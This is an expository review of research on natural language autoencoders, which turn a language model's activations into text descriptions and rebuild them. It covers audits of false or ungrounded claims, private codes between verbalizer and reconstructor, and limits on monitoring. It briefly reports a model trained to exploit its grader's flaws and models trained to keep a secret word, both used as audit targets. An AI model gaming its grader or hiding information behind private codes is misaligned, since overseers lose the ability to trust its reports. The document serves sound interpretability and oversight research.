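A language model passes each token of a text (a word or part of a word) through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs a list of numbers for that token, called an activation. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the list has 3,584 entries. The activation depends on the text up to that token and on what the model has computed from it, but people can't interpret the numbers directly.

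The method needs two further models, both built from copies of the explained model. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and outputs an activation. If h is the original activation, z is the description and AR(z) is the rebuilt activation, training minimizes the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²,

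the squared distance between the original and the rebuild. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, writing several descriptions of an activation and becoming more likely to write the kind that led to a close rebuild.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE). FVE is 1 minus the ratio of the rebuilt activations' average squared error to the original activations' average squared distance from their mean. Always guessing the mean scores 0, and a perfect rebuild scores 1.

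Untrained copies write nonsense when given an activation, so the two models first train on guesses written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude reads passages of text and guesses what a model reading them would be thinking about, and each guess is paired with the real activation. This warm start usually brings the fraction of variance explained (FVE) to 0.3–0.4, and joint training then raised it to 0.6–0.8. A penalty during joint training keeps the verbalizer's wording close to the style it learned from the guesses.

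The two models share one score, so they can develop a private code, as L2X's selector and predictor can. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the objective doesn't require the description to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

### Evidence from the original study

To check whether the descriptions contained hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) fell only slightly each time, so the reconstructor relied little on exact wording.

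The researchers also tested whether the words in a description correspond to anything that affects the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. In the description, they changed the rabbit to a mouse and its carrots to cheese. They then rebuilt an activation from both the original and the edited description, and added the difference to the model's real activation. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit".

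Many claims in the explanations were false, and the share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports accuracy for Opus 4.6 of 64% for claims about a passage's theme, 28% for claims about named entities and 24% for claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise users to read for themes and to put more trust in claims that recur at several tokens. When they deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

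### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, turned this idea into an audit of individual claims:

1. Have the verbalizer describe an activation, rebuild the activation and record the score.
2. Have another language model change one specific claim and nothing else, for example by replacing "the arrests of 1519" with "the arrests of 1604".
3. Rebuild from the altered description and record how far the score falls.
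4. Count the claim as grounded if the fall exceeds a threshold.

The score is (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor), where h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and cos measures how closely they point in the same direction. The floor is the average cosine for mismatched pairs, so a score of 0 is chance level and a score of 1 means ĥ points in exactly the same direction as h.

Inaccurate edits can invalidate the audit. One editing model changed only the intended claim 68.4% of the time. Most of its invalid edits also rewrote neighbouring text, which made grounding look about seven times as common as it was. Dingeto switched to a model whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time. Instead of editing the claim, a tester can mask its words with neutral filler, which gave almost the same verdicts as flipping the claim.

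The audit covered 1,517 specific claims from a released pair of models for Qwen-2.5-7B. The descriptions scored 0.84, but only 4.2% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. Random variation explains little of this, because 95% of flips with no signal moved the score by 0.017 or less.

Changing the whole description shows where the score came from:

| Change to the description | Score |
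|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Mask function words such as "the" | 0.72 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask the content words | 0.04 |

The content words together have a large effect on the score, although hardly any specific claim matters alone. Dingeto concludes that the score comes from the general meaning of the description. Much of it may come from the final paragraph, which is usually about the last token of the text. When Zhang and Turner trained a pair using only that paragraph of Claude's guesses, it reached an FVE of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for a pair that used the full guesses.

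The figure of about 2% is a lower bound because the rebuild responds weakly even to information that the activation contains. In a control test, Dingeto added candidate topics to the descriptions and ranked them by their effect on the rebuild. The activations were known to encode the topic, but this method recovered it only 28% of the time. If flips missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share at the middle threshold would be about 7.5%, but this is only a rough guide because the control was a different test. Repetition may also hide some dependence, since a description that mentions a rabbit five times can lose one mention without much effect on the rebuild.

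However, low sensitivity probably isn't the main reason for the result, because the rebuild can't depend on details that the activation doesn't hold. Dingeto also fitted linear probes, which are weighted sums used to read a fact from an activation. After correction for chance, the probes recovered about 6% of the specific facts in the input and 18% of its gist.

An ungrounded claim can still be true, since the audit measures only whether the rebuild depends on it. But in a separate check, about 75% of the claims were false. Generating five descriptions and choosing the most truthful one reduced the share only to 69%.

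Rewarding the verbalizer for grounded clauses did not help either. Two training methods raised that reward, but the share of claims that were grounded at the middle threshold was 2.5% with one and 2.0% with the other, about the same as before. The verbalizer had mostly learned to merge and rearrange its sentences in ways that raised the reward.

### Private codes in invented stories

With real text, it is hard to establish exactly what an activation contains. Dingeto therefore trained small language models on template stories in which someone visits a place with an object, does something and finds something. The tester takes the activation after the name, place and object have appeared, but before the activity and the find. Because the model processes text from left to right, the activation can't contain the activity or the find.

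In one story, Mia went to the forest with a compass, juggled and found a bead. The verbalizer described Mia at the market with a mirror, who paints and then finds a shell. This description scored 0.94, although four of its five facts were wrong. Flipping each fact gave these results:

| Stated fact | True? | Fall in score when flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| Market | No | 0.10 |
| Mirror | No | 0.11 |
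| Paint | No | 0.14 |
| Shell | No | 0.00 |

The rebuild depended most on three false words. The activity had not yet happened when the tester took the activation, so "paint" must have carried information about something else. Dingeto calls such wording a private code if only the reconstructor that trained with the verbalizer can use it. For example, if the verbalizer writes "market" whenever the story is set in a forest, the reconstructor can learn to rebuild a forest from that word.

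These codes appeared in all five standard training runs, across two types of story. For facts that carried a code, the share of grounded claims was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share of true claims.

The paraphrasing check in the original study detects codes in the choice or order of words, but it can't rule out codes that use the ordinary meaning of a false statement. A good paraphrase of "at the market" still mentions a market, so a reconstructor that decodes "market" as "forest" will still rebuild the activation for "forest".

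### Swapping the reader

Dingeto's second check replaces the reconstructor with an independent reader:

1. Train another reconstructor for the same explained model, without showing it any descriptions from the pair under test.
2. Score the original descriptions with both reconstructors.
3. Flip each claim again and compare how much each reconstructor depends on it.

If a claim matters only to the original reconstructor, it is probably part of a private code. In the invented stories, 53% to 89% of claims in the coded positions were grounded with the original reconstructor, but only 8% to 23% with an independent one. True claims remained grounded, so the independent reconstructor wasn't simply worse at rebuilding activations. Dingeto got almost the same result after training the independent reconstructor on descriptions with different sentence patterns and fact order, which suggests that the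 result didn't depend on a shared template.

The swap is harder with a real model because nobody has a set of accurate descriptions for training a new reconstructor. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, instead used the reconstructor from another released pair. This reconstructor, made for Gemma-3-12B, turned a Qwen description and several candidate summaries of the conversation into Gemma activations. The summary whose activation was closest to the description's counted as its choice. It picked the true summary about as well as Qwen's own reconstructor did, so Qwen's pair showed no sign of a useful private code. Gemma's own reconstructor scored 12 points higher than Qwen's on Gemma descriptions, on a measure of how much the description helped, but that advantage reversed when Denamganaï reworded the true summaries.

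These results suggest that private codes are a smaller problem in the released pairs than in the invented stories. The warm start may be part of the reason, but the story experiments had one too. The swap on real models also tested which summary fits a description, rather than which claims the rebuild depends on, so it could have missed codes that don't affect that choice.

Dingeto's remedy for codes is to change the explained model. During training, extra linear outputs are trained to predict chosen facts from the model's activations, which keeps those facts easy to read. New verbalizers for five such story models developed no codes and stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, 44% of the words that the verbalizer reported from the recent text actually appeared in it, compared with 6% without the remedy. The remedy has to be part of the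 model's training, and it covers only facts that the developer chose in advance.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Even an honest description in plain English can score well without explaining anything. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives the example of a description with two parts. The first lists words that the activation responds to, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second describes the model as deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with a false account of the model's purpose that changes the reconstruction just as little, leaves the score unchanged.

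The October 2026 paper is a philosophical argument, with no new experiments, that reinterprets the original deletion results. In those results, false claims related to the text mattered more to the rebuild than unrelated false claims did. Šekrst and Geld argue that this is expected if the score rewards closeness to the right activation rather than truth. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the experiment didn't test claims about the model's reasoning.

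The rabbit experiment seems to count against Šekrst and Geld, because changing the description changed what the model did. They reply that the edited words picked out a different activation, and that the researchers learned what this activation does by watching the model's output, not from the rebuild score. This seems right. They suggest making such experiments routine. Researchers would edit the part of a description that states a purpose, and mark that part as unverified if the rebuild doesn't change. If the rebuild does change, they would add the difference to the model's activation and check whether the model behaves as the description predicts. But a failed prediction would be weak evidence, since the rabbit edit worked only about half the time.

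Denamganaï, also writing in October 2026, proves that no rebuild score can guarantee a readable description. If the verbalizer swaps "rewarded" and "punished" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before rebuilding, every rebuilt activation and therefore every score stays the same, but a person reading the descriptions learns the opposite of the truth. The proof covers any such consistent relabelling of texts, but it doesn't show that training will produce one.

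Zhang and Turner tried to produce a pair that rebuilds activations well from false explanations, and came close. They asked Claude for false guesses instead of its best ones and used them for the warm start of a Qwen pair. After the warm start, this pair's FVE was 0.33, against 0.61 for a normal pair, but joint training almost closed the gap, raising them to 0.68 and 0.70. Claude judged only 0.7% of the claims from the pair started on false guesses plausible, meaning true of the text. For the normal pair, the share fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end. Even Claude's false guesses usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may account for much of the successful rebuilding.

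Joint training removed some of what the warm start introduced. When Zhang and Turner had Claude end every guess with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 steps of joint training. A fixed sentence takes up space without helping the reconstructor distinguish one activation from another. A false statement that varies with the text can still help the reconstructor, so training is less likely to remove it.

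To measure what a reader can learn from the descriptions, Denamganaï took 96 conversations from WildChat, a collection of people's exchanges with a chatbot, and ran Qwen2.5-7B on them to obtain its activations. A language model wrote short true accounts of each conversation, then made up to eight false versions of each by changing one or two claims. Another language model read the verbalizer's description and chose the account it supported. The score is the share of false accounts that the true one beat, with ties counting as half. The accounts themselves could give clues, so Denamganaï repeated the test with a description from another conversation:

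| What the judge read | Accounts of other conversations | Altered accounts | Altered accounts, wrong conversation's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 0.857 | 0.615 | 0.563 |
| Transcript | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.603 |

The descriptions were usually enough to identify the right conversation, but they helped little in telling a true account from a close false one. They closed 12% of the gap between 0.563 and a perfect score, and about 25% of the corresponding gap for Gemma. Some of this shortfall is expected, since a short description of one activation can't include every detail of a conversation, and a linear probe of the activation did little better.

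A further experiment tested whether the descriptions captured a fact that the transcript doesn't reveal. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter after reading a hint, such as a professor's opinion. Denamganaï then asked the questions again without the hint to find out whether it had changed the answer. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. No method of reading the descriptions closed more than 8% of the gap to a perfect score.

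### Replies and newer results

Descriptions can help an investigator even when they omit or invent a great deal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in the system that graded it. AI agents with access to the descriptions could find the root cause of its behaviour without seeing the training data. In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. In both cases, other evidence confirmed what the descriptions suggested.

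Šekrst and Geld accept this use, but point out that confirmation is hardest where auditors most want it. For example, nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested. Experiments can show that some internal state changes with how realistic the test is, but that state might represent the prompt's artificial style rather than a belief.

Tests with known answers offer firmer support. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models trained to keep a word secret in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They subtracted the original model's activations from each altered model's and had a verbalizer describe the difference. For most of the models, the description revealed the word.

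*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), a November paper whose second author also worked on the original study, is the closest thing to a reply from the original team. It evaluates descriptions by what they help people find out. Qwen3-8B guessed a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself, for almost every wording of the question. The descriptions therefore revealed something that the model represented but couldn't readily report. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better from the text alone.

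Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, which announced the method, reports that descriptions become more informative as the rebuild improves. In Bazzani and Mossing's runs, all measures improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, the rebuild kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the methods behind mathematical answers. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training replaces information useful to an auditor with information more useful for rebuilding. A developer who stops training at the highest rebuild score may therefore choose a less useful verbalizer.

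Results on their test for the influence of hints stopped improving after those first 100 steps. They suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe is evidence against this as a general explanation, though Denamganaï used a different Qwen model and a different version of the task.

Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for true statements and a penalty for false ones, as judged by a language model. When they applied these throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. Applying them only for the last 50 steps made the claims substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. But the judge can check only claims about the text, so a verbalizer trained this way may name the right king and still invent the model's reason for mentioning him.
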